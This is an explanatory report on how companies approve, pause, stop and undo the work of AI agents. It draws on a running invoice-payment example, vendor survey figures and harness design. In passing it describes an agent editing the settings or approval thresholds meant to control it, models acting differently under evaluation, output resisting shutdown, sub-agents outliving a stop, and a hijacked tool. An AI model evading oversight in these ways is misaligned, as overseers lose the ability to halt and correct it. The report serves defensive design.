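# Human intervention and stop mechanisms for autonomous AI systems in companies

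## What it means to intervene in, stop and undo the work of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through other software. Companies use agents to pay invoices, change customer records, handle support requests and run computer systems. Most agents are built around a large language model, a system that takes in text and produces text. Chatbots use the same kind of model, but agents also have access to accounts, files and business software, so they can act on their errors. A wrong account number from a chatbot misinforms the person who reads it, but an agent can send money to that account before anyone has seen the number.

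Human intervention is any act by which a person approves, corrects, redirects, pauses or stops an agent's work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agentic systems as "intended to operate without continuous human intervention". In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) sketches a scale of autonomy. At the lower end, a tool only proposes actions and a person approves each one. Further up, a system completes well-defined subtasks and hands control back when it meets something unexpected. At the top, it runs continuously and people can only override it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a setting that a company can adjust for each task and each tool, so one agent can sit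 at several points on this scale.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself is not an agent, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out, because nothing in it keeps an interaction going. Ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, does that. The harness runs the model, carries out its requests and holds its access rights, usually as credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) that let the agent use an account or service.

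Model and harness work in a loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets the loop out step by step. For an agent that pays a supplier, it runs as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the task, with a list of the available tools and the form that a request for each must take.
2. The model returns a tool call, which is a request that the harness do something. Here the call names the payment tool and gives a supplier, an account number and an amount.
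3. The harness extracts these details and makes the payment through the company's banking software.
4. The harness sends the model a new message containing the exchange so far and the result, such as a confirmation or an error.
5. The model returns either another tool call, which takes the loop back to step 3, or a final answer, which ends it.

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for agents in office settings, describes the same loop in symbols. An agentic system is S = (M, H, E), where M is the model, H the harness and E the environment, which is everything the agent's actions can change. For the payment agent, E includes the bank account, the ledger and the supplier records. At turn t, the harness builds an observation o<sub>t</sub> for the model from the environment's state s<sub>t</sub> and the history of the work. The model produces text and, in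 some turns, an action request a<sub>t</sub>, but it never acts on E directly. The harness checks a<sub>t</sub> and, if its rules permit, executes it, and the environment moves to s<sub>t+1</sub>.

Writers still use the word "harness" in different ways. Some reserve it for the software that runs during a task, and call the instructions and tool definitions that developers prepare beforehand the "scaffold". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* argues that the two overlap in practice, because the harness keeps rebuilding the instructions and tool definitions while the agent runs. Under the broad definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), which suits the question of stopping, the harness determines what input the model receives, which tools it may call, how the system recovers from failures and when execution may stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*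 (2026), a survey of agent design, also assigns the detection, constraint and repair of errors to the harness. In a working company system, the harness is seldom one program. Perez counts the program that runs the model as part of it, along with the tool connectors and any outside services they link to.

### From output to action

In a payment, the model only produces text. Perez gives the example of a user telling a model to send an email. The model produces only a request, and whether the email is sent depends on the program that holds the mail account. Anthropic likewise writes in its documentation that the model "never runs anything on its own".

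An agent halts if the harness does not execute its next tool call, so nobody has to change the model or obtain its cooperation. The model does not continue by itself, because each further step needs a new message from the harness. The harness is conventional software, so conventional measures work on it, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. Perez adds that output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect unless a program executes it.

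This offers only limited reassurance, because the harness executes whatever its rules permit, and they may permit a great deal. Bisconti and colleagues note that a model with full command-line access, which lets it run almost any operation on a computer, poses different risks from a model that can only edit certain files. With wide enough access, an agent could use a permitted tool call to change the settings meant to stop it.

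Part of the loop may also be outside the control of the deployer, the company that uses the AI system in its own work. Anthropic, for example, runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers. A single request from a customer's software can then trigger several searches or code runs before any response comes back. The provider, the company that supplies the system, operates the loop for those steps, and the deployer usually sees them only once they are complete.

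A company can also write "wait for approval before paying" into the model's instructions. This is a much weaker control than a rule in the harness, although the two can look alike when written down. The instruction only influences which tool calls the model proposes, whereas the rule determines whether a call takes effect. Perez observes that even a firmly worded instruction is only one of the factors that shape the model's output.

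### Kinds of intervention

Interventions differ in when they come and in what they leave running.

| Intervention | What happens to the agent's work | With an agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The agent waits until a person allows or refuses the next action | A clerk confirms a payment before it leaves |
| Correct | The work continues with a detail that a person has changed | A clerk replaces a wrong account number |
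| Redirect | The work continues under new instructions | A clerk takes one supplier off the day's list |
| Pause | The work halts, and the harness keeps its state | Payments wait during a check, then resume at the same invoice |
| Stop | The run ends, and further work needs a new start | No more payments leave until someone starts a new run |
| Isolate | The agent keeps running without certain networks, data or tools | The agent still reads invoices but cannot reach the bank |
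| Undo | The agent's status does not change; people repair the results | The company restores its ledger and asks for money back |

An approval gate is a point at which an agent must wait for a person. Zhou and colleagues find three common arrangements for human review. In the first, the agent waits before every action that could have consequences. In the second, it acts first, and a person inspects the result before the work goes further. In the third, it runs alone and calls for a person only when a warning sign appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible action.

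Pausing and stopping both halt an agent, but after a stop nothing resumes by itself. A pause suits a doubt that someone can settle quickly, since the agent then picks up where it left off. A stop is safer if the fault may lie in the work already done, such as a list of account numbers the agent has copied wrongly. Isolation makes sense when the agent has other work that should continue, or when an abrupt end would cause trouble.

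A "kill switch" is the common name for a control that stops an agent or a group of agents at once. Perez objects to the phrase because it suggests a machine that is either on or off, while a halt in one place may leave activity running in another. Harnesses in commercial use enforce maximum numbers of steps, time limits and cost ceilings, according to Zhou and colleagues. When such a preset limit halts the work without a person deciding to do so, it is called an automatic stop, or a "circuit breaker" among engineers.

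None of these halts repairs what the agent has already done. A company can sometimes restore its data to an earlier saved state, which is called a rollback. If money has left the bank, the company instead needs a compensating action, a new step that offsets the old one, such as a refund. The halt itself should end in a safe state, in which neither the process nor any half-finished work causes further harm. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "safe state" in its stop-button clause for high-risk systems.

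### The other safeguards

Intervention is one of several groups of controls. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends live monitoring and interruption during a task, mandatory approval for certain decisions, and auditing and reversibility afterwards. It also lists a larger number of measures that do not depend on a person stepping in.

Most such lists begin with access limits, which confine an agent to the data, accounts and tools that its task requires. Security engineers call this principle least privilege. A payment agent that can pay only suppliers already on file will do less damage when something goes wrong than one that can also add new suppliers. Testing takes place mainly before deployment, in a closed environment where the agent's errors do no harm, and includes deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave. Test results are not fully reliable because, as the Australian Signals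 Directorate mentions, models may behave differently during an evaluation. Developers train the model, for example on simulated attacks, so that it proposes fewer harmful actions, and companies train their staff to understand what the agent can and cannot do.

Monitoring and logging happen while the agent runs. Monitoring means watching its tool calls, decisions and results for signs of trouble, and logging means recording them. Both can be difficult, because an agent's logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured, and some tools do their work where the monitoring system can't observe it.

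These safeguards and the stop depend on one another. Monitoring shows people when to halt an agent, but without a way to halt it they can only watch the damage grow. Logs show which actions someone must undo. Access limits reduce the harm an agent can do before it is halted, but they do not end a run that has gone wrong within those limits. Perez describes the stop as a fail-safe for when the ordinary safeguards have already failed. On this view, a company with good access limits still needs a stop, because the two address different moments in the same failure.

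### Why an agent is harder to stop than ordinary software

The Australian Signals Directorate stresses that AI systems are still IT systems, and some of the difficulty is old, since a transfer sent by a conventional payroll program is as hard to recover as one sent by an agent. Agents make the difficulty worse in several ways. They can work faster than people can follow. Perez imagines an investment agent that sells off a portfolio before its owner has read the confirmations. They also choose their own route through a task, so the same request can lead to different actions on different days. One task may involve the bank, the ledger, the email system and a supplier's website, and halting the agent in one of these does not necessarily halt it in the others. When the agent is halted, some of its actions may already be under way or scheduled for later, and other systems will carry out the instructions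 it has sent them whether or not it is still running. Some agents also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and the people in charge do not always see them. These sub-agents may keep working, with their own credentials, after the first agent is stopped.

### The invoice agent

The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the risk of involving agents in supplier payments with a scenario in which an organisation lets an agent manage procurement approvals and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent, so the organisation discovers the attack late. The agencies generally advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly,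 this advice would rule out letting an agent make payments without approval. A company that goes beyond it depends even more on being able to intervene.

The running example is a simpler case, with invented figures and no attacker. A company has an agent that pays 600 supplier invoices in a ten-hour working day. For 60 of them, the agent must wait at an approval gate until someone in finance allows the payment. The other 540 go out without approval, at a steady 54 an hour, and average 1,000 euros each. One day the agent starts sending 10% of these payments to the wrong accounts.

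## How companies rank human intervention and stopping among their safeguards

The company with the faulty invoice agent cannot pay for every safeguard. It could require approval for more payments, monitor the agent more closely, narrow its access to the bank, or build a better way to stop it. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what other companies have chosen. Human approval or review is among the safeguards they report most often. Far fewer report a way to terminate an agent, though most of the published figures do not cover termination.

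The available figures show only indirectly how companies rank a stop function among their safeguards. They cover the controls companies have, what companies consider when setting rules for agents, their next spending priorities, and how much they let agents do alone. These figures may not agree, because a company may consider a stop function essential and still not have one, or may already have one and spend its next budget on something else. A survey could test the ranking directly by asking companies which safeguard matters most from a list that includes a stop function.

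### Which safeguards companies have

Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) has the most useful list of controls. Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive data, surveyed 225 leaders in security, IT and risk management across ten industries and eight regions. The report gives the share of organisations that lacked each of seven controls and the share that planned to add it.

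"Human-in-the-loop" means that a person reviews or approves what an AI system does. Data minimization gives the system only the data it needs, and purpose binding uses technical controls to restrict it to authorised tasks and data. Input validation checks what goes into the system. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Kiteworks' figures.

| Safeguard | Have it | Plan to add it | Would have it if every plan succeeded | Share of those without it who plan it |
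|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | 59% | 23% | 82% | 56% |
| Continuous monitoring | 58% | 24% | 82% | 57% |
| Data minimization | 56% | 33% | 89% | 75% |
| Input validation | 46% | 36% | 82% | 67% |
| Network isolation | 45% | 34% | 79% | 62% |
| Kill switch | 40% | 34% | 74% | 57% |
| Purpose binding | 37% | 39% | 76% | 62% |

The exact order is uncertain, because even a perfectly random sample of 225 would have a margin of error of about ±6.5 percentage points for a figure near 50%. The differences among human-in-the-loop, monitoring and data minimization are therefore too small to rank them, as is the difference between kill switches and purpose binding. But the 19-point gap between human-in-the-loop and kill switches is too wide to be due to chance.

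Kiteworks describes the pattern as a gap between watching and stopping. It counts human-in-the-loop, monitoring and data minimization as watching, and kill switches, purpose binding and isolation as stopping, and puts the gap at 15 to 20 points. This grouping is doubtful. Data minimization limits access, as purpose binding does, yet Kiteworks counts it as watching. A reviewer who can refuse an action is also intervening, not merely watching. The gap is less even than Kiteworks suggests, because isolation trails the "watching" controls by only 11 to 14 points.

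Three safeguards can be counted as interventions: human-in-the-loop, which 59% of companies have, isolation (45%) and kill switches (40%). Access limits vary just as much, from 56% for data minimization to 37% for purpose binding, so on these figures companies have not neglected intervention as a whole. They more often have a person look at an agent's work than a way to cut the agent off. One likely reason is that a company can add a review step to one process at a time, whereas a dependable stop has to reach every system in which the agent is active.

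The 59% probably overstates how common approval gates are. A company could tick "human-in-the-loop" if a clerk must release each payment, but also if someone reads through the day's payments in the evening, when it is too late to stop them.

The kill-switch figure shows how many organisations say they have a kill switch, which may differ from how many can stop an agent. Kiteworks treats the 60% without one as unable to quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, but a company with no control of that name may still be able to revoke the agent's credentials or close its bank access. For a single payment agent, this could be enough. A reported kill switch may also fail when someone needs it.

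Kiteworks also breaks the results down by industry and region, and reports that 76% of government organisations lack a kill switch, compared with 59% in healthcare and 46% in technology. These comparisons rest on very few answers, because the survey had 225 respondents across ten industries, an average of about 22 per industry. The published government percentages, such as 76%, 81% and 90%, are all consistent with a group of 21 people, where one answer would change the result by almost five points.

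### The follow-up survey of 2026

Kiteworks asked again in the second quarter of 2026, surveying 459 security, compliance and technology professionals. In its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026), only 30% of respondents report having a kill switch for AI agents and 26% purpose binding. Taken at face value, the share with a kill switch fell by ten percentage points within months.

Companies are unlikely to have removed that many kill switches. The two surveys questioned different people, and half of the 2026 respondents came from the European Union and the United Kingdom. The 2026 wording is also stricter in places, since Kiteworks now counts kill switches that an organisation has "formally deployed". The two figures are better read as separate estimates that put the share of organisations with a kill switch between three and four in ten.

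The 30% figure for kill switches is also hard to interpret because it is a share of all respondents, including those with nothing running that a kill switch could stop. Only 64% of the organisations in the 2026 survey had AI in production, meaning in live use for real work. At most 47% of those organisations had a kill switch, and that assumes no organisation without AI in production reported having one.

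Kiteworks also compares the new results with its own forecast, but it misstates the forecast in a way that makes it look more accurate. It gives "60% lacking" as its 2026 projection for kill switches, against a measured 70%. In the earlier report, 60% was the share without one at the time, and the projection was that 26 to 36% would still lack one at the end of 2026. The 70% measured in the second quarter is far above that range.

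The newer survey also weakens the contrast between monitoring and stopping. Behavioural monitoring, which looks for unusual conduct by an AI system, stands at 31%, about the same as kill switches. The first survey has a similar result that is not reflected in its headline: 60% of organisations lacked a way to detect anomalies in AI behaviour, the same share that lacked a kill switch. Monitoring ranks well ahead of stopping when the survey item is general, such as "continuous monitoring", but not when it describes something that could help a person decide when to stop an agent.

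### What guides the rules, and where the money goes

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, came closer to asking what companies consider important. Its *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 63% of organisations use the risk of an action as a primary signal for governing agents, and 53% use human authorization. The survey covered 418 IT and security professionals and was conducted online in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Token Security, which sells software for controlling the access of AI agents and other non-human accounts, commissioned the survey.

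This is the highest that human intervention ranks on any list resembling a ranking by importance, but the list ranks considerations, not safeguards. The two leading answers are also linked, because the risk of an action usually determines whether someone must authorise it. "Human authorization" is ambiguous. It may mean that a person has approved this particular action, or that the person on whose behalf the agent works has the right to take it. An agent that pays an invoice for the head of finance could have authorization in the second sense even if nobody has looked at the payment.

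Spending priorities follow a different order. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 29% of organisations named risk management, 28% monitoring and 19% permission control. The shares add up to 76%, which suggests that each respondent chose one answer. Neither approval nor stopping is among these three, but the categories are so broad that they may include stop mechanisms. A company that buys a tool for revoking an agent's credentials could reasonably classify it as permission control, and one that writes a shutdown plan could classify it as risk management.

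Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, Aembit's *The Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), includes controls for revoking a running agent's access among the capabilities that organisations need. It lists these controls with agent identities and short-lived access, so anyone searching the survey for a kill switch would miss them.

According to Kiteworks, more than a third of organisations plan to add a kill switch, while only 23% plan to add human-in-the-loop review. Kiteworks concludes that organisations have identified the right gaps. Much of the difference arises because more organisations lack a kill switch to begin with. Of the organisations without a kill switch, 57% plan to add one, and of those without human-in-the-loop review, 56% plan to add it. Data minimization attracts far more interest, with 75% of the organisations that lack it planning to add it.

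The companies' plans would not change the order much. If every organisation carried out its plans, kill switches would be the least common of the seven controls, at 74%. Kiteworks assumes that companies complete 60 to 70% of their security plans, and at 70%, about 64% would have a kill switch. In the 2026 follow-up, 43% of respondents named AI security and governance as their top investment priority for the next year, but that category covers every safeguard in the table, so the figure can't be used to rank them.

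### How much companies let agents do alone

Most surveys measure human control indirectly, by how much freedom companies give their agents. Their results vary so widely that they seem to contradict one another.

iBusiness' *Jede zweite Firma setzt KI-Agenten ein* (2026) reports that 54% of companies in Germany use AI agents but only 5% would let them decide fully autonomously. *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* (2026), from the Russian trade publication Sostav, reports that 10% of companies allow agents to make decisions without human involvement. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 13% use fully autonomous models, while 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and have people review the riskier ones. Dynatrace's *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point*, a summary of a survey of 919 leaders responsible for agentic AI, also reports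 that 13% of organisations rely exclusively on fully autonomous agents.

Other surveys give the impression that companies have largely given up control over their agents. The consulting firm EY (2026) reports that 41% of surveyed companies let agents make or approve major business decisions. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers changes to live software. In an August survey by the news site VentureBeat, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said their organisation allowed certain changes to go ahead on automated test results alone or was preparing to allow this within a year.

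These answers can all be true at once. A company that lets an agent release one kind of software update without review counts toward VentureBeat's 56% but not toward the 13%. A company that only plans to do this also counts toward the 56%. The German 5% measures what companies would permit, while EY's 41% measures what they already permit. Most of the difference between the figures comes from the words "fully", "major" and "certain".

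How autonomous a company appears in these surveys depends heavily on their wording. At the invoice company, 540 of the 600 daily payments leave the bank before a person has seen them. Because the other 60 must wait for approval, the company would not count as fully autonomous in any of the surveys. In the Cloud Security Alliance's terms, it combines autonomy for low-risk tasks with human review of riskier ones, which makes it sound cautious.

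Counting decisions instead of companies avoids this problem. Dynatrace reports that humans verify 69% of agentic AI decisions. On that measure, the invoice company would score 10%. The 69% is hard to treat as a precise count because few leaders can know what share of their agents' decisions somebody has checked. "Verified" could also mean checked either before or after the action. More informatively, 45% of the Dynatrace respondents have trouble defining when an agent may act alone and when it needs human approval, so many companies that accept the need for approval have evidently not decided when to require it.

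Human involvement appears even stronger among software developers. SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) reports a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, of 1,100 developers and technology professionals in 177 countries. It found that 63% rarely or never allow agents to complete tasks without human intervention, and 60% say that agents cannot make system changes without approval. "Intervention" here can be anything from rewriting a line of code to answering an agent's question, so the 63% figure is weak evidence about halting agents. The respondents are individuals, some of them students, and they describe their own practice as much as any company's policy.

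Executives' willingness to let AI act by itself depends on the task. *KI im Unternehmen* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a survey by the engineering and consulting company Expleo in which 68% of executives would let AI organise calendars and meetings by itself. Acceptance falls to 57% for low-risk administrative measures, 55% for decisions within clearly defined rules, 44% for both financial and budget decisions and staffing and hiring, and 43% for business strategy. Fiedler gives no sample size, so the one-point difference between the lowest figures is too small to interpret, but the fall of about 25 points from calendars to strategy is a clear pattern.

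Fiedler attributes this to how costly an error is and how easily someone can reverse it. That is plausible, and an Expleo manager quoted in the article makes the same point about budgets. However, the survey cannot separate the two factors, because strategic and hiring decisions are both expensive and hard to undo. The survey also leaves unclear whether executives would treat paying an invoice as a decision within clear rules, which 55% would hand over, or as a financial decision, which only 44% would.

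These attitudes don't seem fixed, either. VentureBeat's figure for unreviewed software changes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, which Plumb takes as a sign of growing hesitation. But release policies at large companies rarely change that fast, and part of the fall may come from a different set of respondents in August. Even the lower figure includes plans as well as current practice.

### Approval ranks high and termination ranks low

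The answers follow a rough order when approval and stopping have separate columns. A dash means the survey's published results give no figure.

| What companies reported | Survey | Who paid for it | Approval or review by a person | Stopping or cutting off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in place | Kiteworks, 225 leaders, 2025 | Kiteworks | 59%, level with monitoring at the top | Isolation 45%, kill switch 40% |
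| Controls in place | Kiteworks, 459 professionals, second quarter of 2026 | Kiteworks | – | Kill switch 30% |
| Controls planned | Kiteworks, 225 leaders, 2025 | Kiteworks | 23%, lowest of seven | Isolation and kill switch 34% each |
| Signals for governing agents | Cloud Security Alliance, 418 professionals, January 2026 | Token Security | Human authorization 53%, behind action risk at 63% | – |
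| Priorities | Cloud Security Alliance, 418 professionals, January 2026 | Token Security | Not among the three leading answers | Not among the three leading answers |
| Autonomy in practice | Dynatrace, 919 leaders, 2026 report | Dynatrace | Humans verify 69% of decisions | – |
| Autonomy in practice | Stack Overflow, 1,100 technology professionals, reported June 2026 | Stack Overflow | 63% rarely or never let agents finish without intervention | – |
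| Autonomy acceptable to executives | Expleo, executives, reported August 2026 | Expleo | 44% accept AI financial decisions without a person | – |

There is fairly good evidence that companies rank human approval highly among their safeguards. Dynatrace, Stack Overflow and the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed different groups with differently worded questions, and each found that most respondents keep a person involved in at least part of the work. IT Finanzmagazin's *Finanzinstitute setzen bei Agentic AI auf menschliche Kontrolle* (2026) reports the same preference among banks and insurers.

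The evidence that companies rank termination low is thinner, because all the direct figures come from Kiteworks. A Cloud Security Alliance survey offers some indirect support. In it, 68% of organisations review their agents' permissions and 59% clearly document what each agent is for, but only 21% have a formal process for permanently retiring agents, and just 19% are highly confident that they retire them fully. Companies seem to put more effort into setting agents up properly than into retiring them. Unlike an emergency stop, retirement is planned, but both require a company to find everything the agent can still reach.

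How high "intervention" ranks therefore depends on which kind the survey describes. The word covers both a clerk approving a payment and an engineer shutting down a whole group of agents, and approval is much more common. The surveys do not show that companies consider shutdown unimportant. Companies may treat approval as the ordinary control and shutdown as a backup to build later, which would fit the large share of kill switches still at the planning stage. They may also assume that their existing IT controls are enough.

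### Reading surveys of safeguards

Almost all of these surveys come from vendors, and each one tends to emphasise a shortage that its sponsor's product addresses. Dynatrace sells software for monitoring IT systems, and it concludes in its summary that such monitoring should become the way companies control agents. Token Security sells software that finds unknown agents and manages their permissions, and the survey it commissioned leads with unknown agents.

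The clearest case is Kiteworks, whose security chief, Frank Balonis, used the 2025 figures in an article for TechInformed to argue that most organisations can watch an agent misbehave but cannot stop it. He mainly proposes controlling agents at the point where they read data, through verified identities, access rules, encryption and audit logs. Kiteworks sells such controls. They might have limited what the invoice agent could see but would not have recalled a payment.

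A sponsor's interest affects which questions the survey asks, how it groups the answers and what it puts in the headline, but it does not make the answers false. The Cloud Security Alliance had its own research analysts interpret the data, which guards against a slanted reading but cannot make up for questions that nobody asked. The raw percentages for individual controls are usually better evidence than the totals and gaps that a sponsor calculates from them. Agreement between sponsors with different products is also better evidence than a large sample from one of them, so the evidence on approval is stronger than the evidence on kill switches.

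The respondents are another source of error. People who answer an online survey about agent security are probably more interested in the subject than the average manager, so their companies may be better protected than most. They may also be mistaken about their own companies. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% expressed high confidence that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown ones in the previous year, and a company cannot stop an agent it has not found. Kiteworks reports that 49% of its 2026 respondents could not name their organisation's system for collecting security logs without asking a colleague. Someone who does not know which system holds the logs may not know whether a kill switch covers every agent either.

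Rankings also depend on which safeguards a survey lists. Kiteworks' first survey has one item for human-in-the-loop and one for kill switches. The second scores 19 capabilities, with separate items for a kill switch, network isolation, a single point for revoking an agent's access everywhere, and a process for rolling back or restricting an AI system. It also narrows human review to a check before AI systems access high-risk data. A company with a good approval gate for payments but none for data would therefore count as having human review in the first survey but not in the second.

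How widely companies use a safeguard does not show whether it works. None of the figures above compares the losses of companies that had a stop with the losses of companies that did not. Kiteworks comes closest by reporting that organisations with good audit trails score 20 to 32 points higher on its other AI measures, and it calls audit trails a "keystone" for that reason. This shows that organisations with one control tend to have others, but large budgets or strict regulators could produce the same pattern even if audit trails had no effect. Similarly, the 59% for human-in-the-loop shows that review is common but does not measure how many errors reviewers catch.

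For the invoice company, the surveys are useful mainly as a warning that its own answers could mislead. It could truthfully report human review, monitoring and a kill switch, and look better protected than most of Kiteworks' respondents, even though the faulty payments are among those that nobody reviews.

### What the public wants

The general public puts stopping much higher. Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reports that 92% of people in Germany want an off switch for all AI systems. Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, had its research arm survey a representative sample of 1,006 people aged 16 and over. *Not-Aus für KI*, published by manage it, reports that support exceeds 90% in every age group, although the groups disagree about much else. For instance, IT Finanzmagazin's *Not-Aus-Schalter für alle KI-Systeme?* (2026) reports that 62% of people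 aged 65 and over are mainly worried about AI systems that plan and act by themselves, while 58% of those under 30 are mainly confident.

This poll has a better sample than most of the company surveys, and its sponsor represents an industry that would have to build the switches. Bitkom's 92% measures how many people want a switch, while Kiteworks' 30 or 40% measures how many companies have one, so the gap doesn't show that companies ignore what people want. "All AI systems" covers everything from a company's payment agent to the largest models, and 49% of the respondents fear that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity. Many of them may have had that danger in mind when they asked for a switch, rather than an error such as a payment to the wrong account.

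Respondents also did not have to choose between an off switch and closer monitoring, or say who should be allowed to press the switch and what should happen to work in progress. In the same poll, 85% wanted stricter rules for especially powerful AI, slightly fewer than wanted an off switch. Most respondents supported both.

Approval is just as popular with the public when it takes little effort. IT Finanzmagazin also cites a study by the consultancy Sopra Steria in which 94% of customers in Europe say they want to approve every bank transaction before an AI agent carries it out. A private customer who makes a few transfers a month could do that, but if the invoice company adopted the same rule, someone in finance would have to approve all 600 payments a day, ten times as many as now.

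## Choosing which actions wait for a person's approval

Approving all 600 payments at two minutes each would take the invoice company 20 hours a day, or two people's entire ten-hour working day. Under the company's existing rule, only the 60 payments that are large or go to new accounts wait for approval, and reviewing them takes two hours. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, calls continuous human oversight of all agent work "impractical at scale". It recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions instead, which means nobody reviews the other actions in advance.

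### Sorting actions by risk

A company can sort most actions by whether someone can reverse them, how much money they move, how many people or systems they affect, and how sensitive the data or settings are.

Reversibility usually matters most. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for automating software development and security, calls it the most important criterion because a reversible error takes only time or money to fix. If someone can restore a deleted draft in a minute, the company loses only that minute. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), reversibility depends on what the tool does and how difficult or expensive a rollback is in practice, not on who authorises the action, so a payment is no easier to recover if a finance director approved it.

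Value is the simplest property to measure, since the amount is in the tool call. Reach is easier to overlook. Changing the account number in a supplier's record moves no money, but it redirects every later payment meant for that supplier, so it deserves more caution than most single payments. Sensitive actions involve things like personal data, contracts or access rights, where the harm may not be measurable in money. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also considers whether an outsider can influence the information behind an action, and whether the action affects the controls themselves. Both apply to the invoice agent, because suppliers write the documents it reads, and if it could edit the approval threshold, it could exempt all its own payments from approval.

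A company should base its treatment of an action on the action's riskiest property, not on an average of all its properties. A payment of 40 euros to a new account looks harmless because the amount is small, but it makes the account a known one, so larger payments to it then look routine.

Approval is sometimes unsuitable even for a risky action because a competent person would need more time to review it than is available. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that the company must then either automate the action without individual approval or not automate it at all. The case for human approval is also weaker where independent software can check the result. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that a scheme with too few categories blocks safe actions, while one with too many becomes a burden to maintain.

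### Before the action, after it, or on a warning sign

Of the three arrangements for human review that Zhou and colleagues describe, only approval before the action reliably prevents a faulty payment from being sent. But a person must then also review all the correct payments in the same category, and the work waits until they do.

Reviewing an action afterwards suits work that the company can still change, such as a ledger entry or a drafted letter. Once a payment has gone out, review mostly just detects errors. A company can instead hold the day's payments in a batch until someone has checked them, which in effect puts the review before the action.

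Calling in a person only when a warning sign appears takes the least time, but how well it works depends on the sign. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent escalate to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. This is a weak safeguard against a misread account number, because a model can misread the number and still be confident.

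Signs that come from the business software are more dependable. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested an AI layer in a working business application for managing customer records. If a request to update a customer matches several records, the software returns the candidates and changes nothing until someone picks one. In 25 trials with the layer's safeguards switched off, two changes to the wrong record passed all the application's own checks. The user had permission to make such changes and the data had the right form, so only a clarifying question or a confirmation step could have caught them. The trials are few, but the same failure can happen with other actions, such as a payment to the wrong supplier's account, which is also permitted and has valid data.

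### Three tiers

In practice, companies can turn this sorting into three tiers.

| Tier | What the harness does | Invoice agent | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Executes the call and logs it | Reads an invoice, looks up a supplier, pays a known account a small amount | Searches documents, edits software in a development environment |
| Proceed and notify | Executes the call and alerts a named person | Moves a payment date within the agreed terms | Changes a rehearsal copy of a live system |
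| Wait | Holds the call until a person decides | Pays a large amount or a new account, changes a supplier's account number | Changes live software |

The middle tier works only if someone reads the alerts and can still reverse the action. Sending an alert for each of the 540 smaller payments would add little, because nobody would read all the alerts and the payments would already have gone through.

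The same action can belong to different tiers in different environments. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that run cloud software, lets agents make changes freely in development, with a notification in the rehearsal environment, and only with approval in the live system. It requires approval for deletions in the first two environments and forbids them in the live system. Such a ban is a useful addition to the three tiers, since some actions are too dangerous to leave to a reviewer who may be in a hurry.

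The order in which rules are checked also matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* applies prohibitions first, then permissions, and sends any action that neither covers to a person, so actions that nobody anticipated when writing the rules wait for approval. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions, also puts refusals first, although Joshi's own harness failed the checklist item that covers this.

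### From tool call to decision

Suppose the agent wants to pay 30,000 euros to a new account. With an approval gate in place, the harness handles the request as follows:

1. It intercepts the tool call before the call reaches the banking software.
2. A policy rule classifies the call, using the amount, the account number and the company's records of accounts it has paid before. This payment has to wait.
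3. The harness saves the run, including the exact call and the state of the work.
4. A reviewer receives the request, with the agent's reason, the full details and a preview of what would change.
5. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the payment, or the deadline passes without an answer.
6. The harness checks an approved payment against the rules again and executes it. If the reviewer has refused, it reports the refusal to the model.

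*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent is told that a call is awaiting approval and can work on other tasks in the meantime. In this example, it could go on to the next invoice.

An approval must apply only to the action the reviewer saw. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties each approval to a hash, a short code that software calculates from the tool's name and the details of the call. If a single digit of a payment's account number changes, the code no longer matches and the approval is void. Approvals also expire, so nobody can use an old one for a different action.

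The second check in step 6 is needed because circumstances can change during the wait. Someone may have paid the invoice by hand, or the company may have blocked the supplier. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, a person's approval becomes one more fact in the system's records, and the harness then evaluates the action again. The approval never releases the action directly. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) requires the same, so the system refuses an action if someone has revoked its authority in the meantime.

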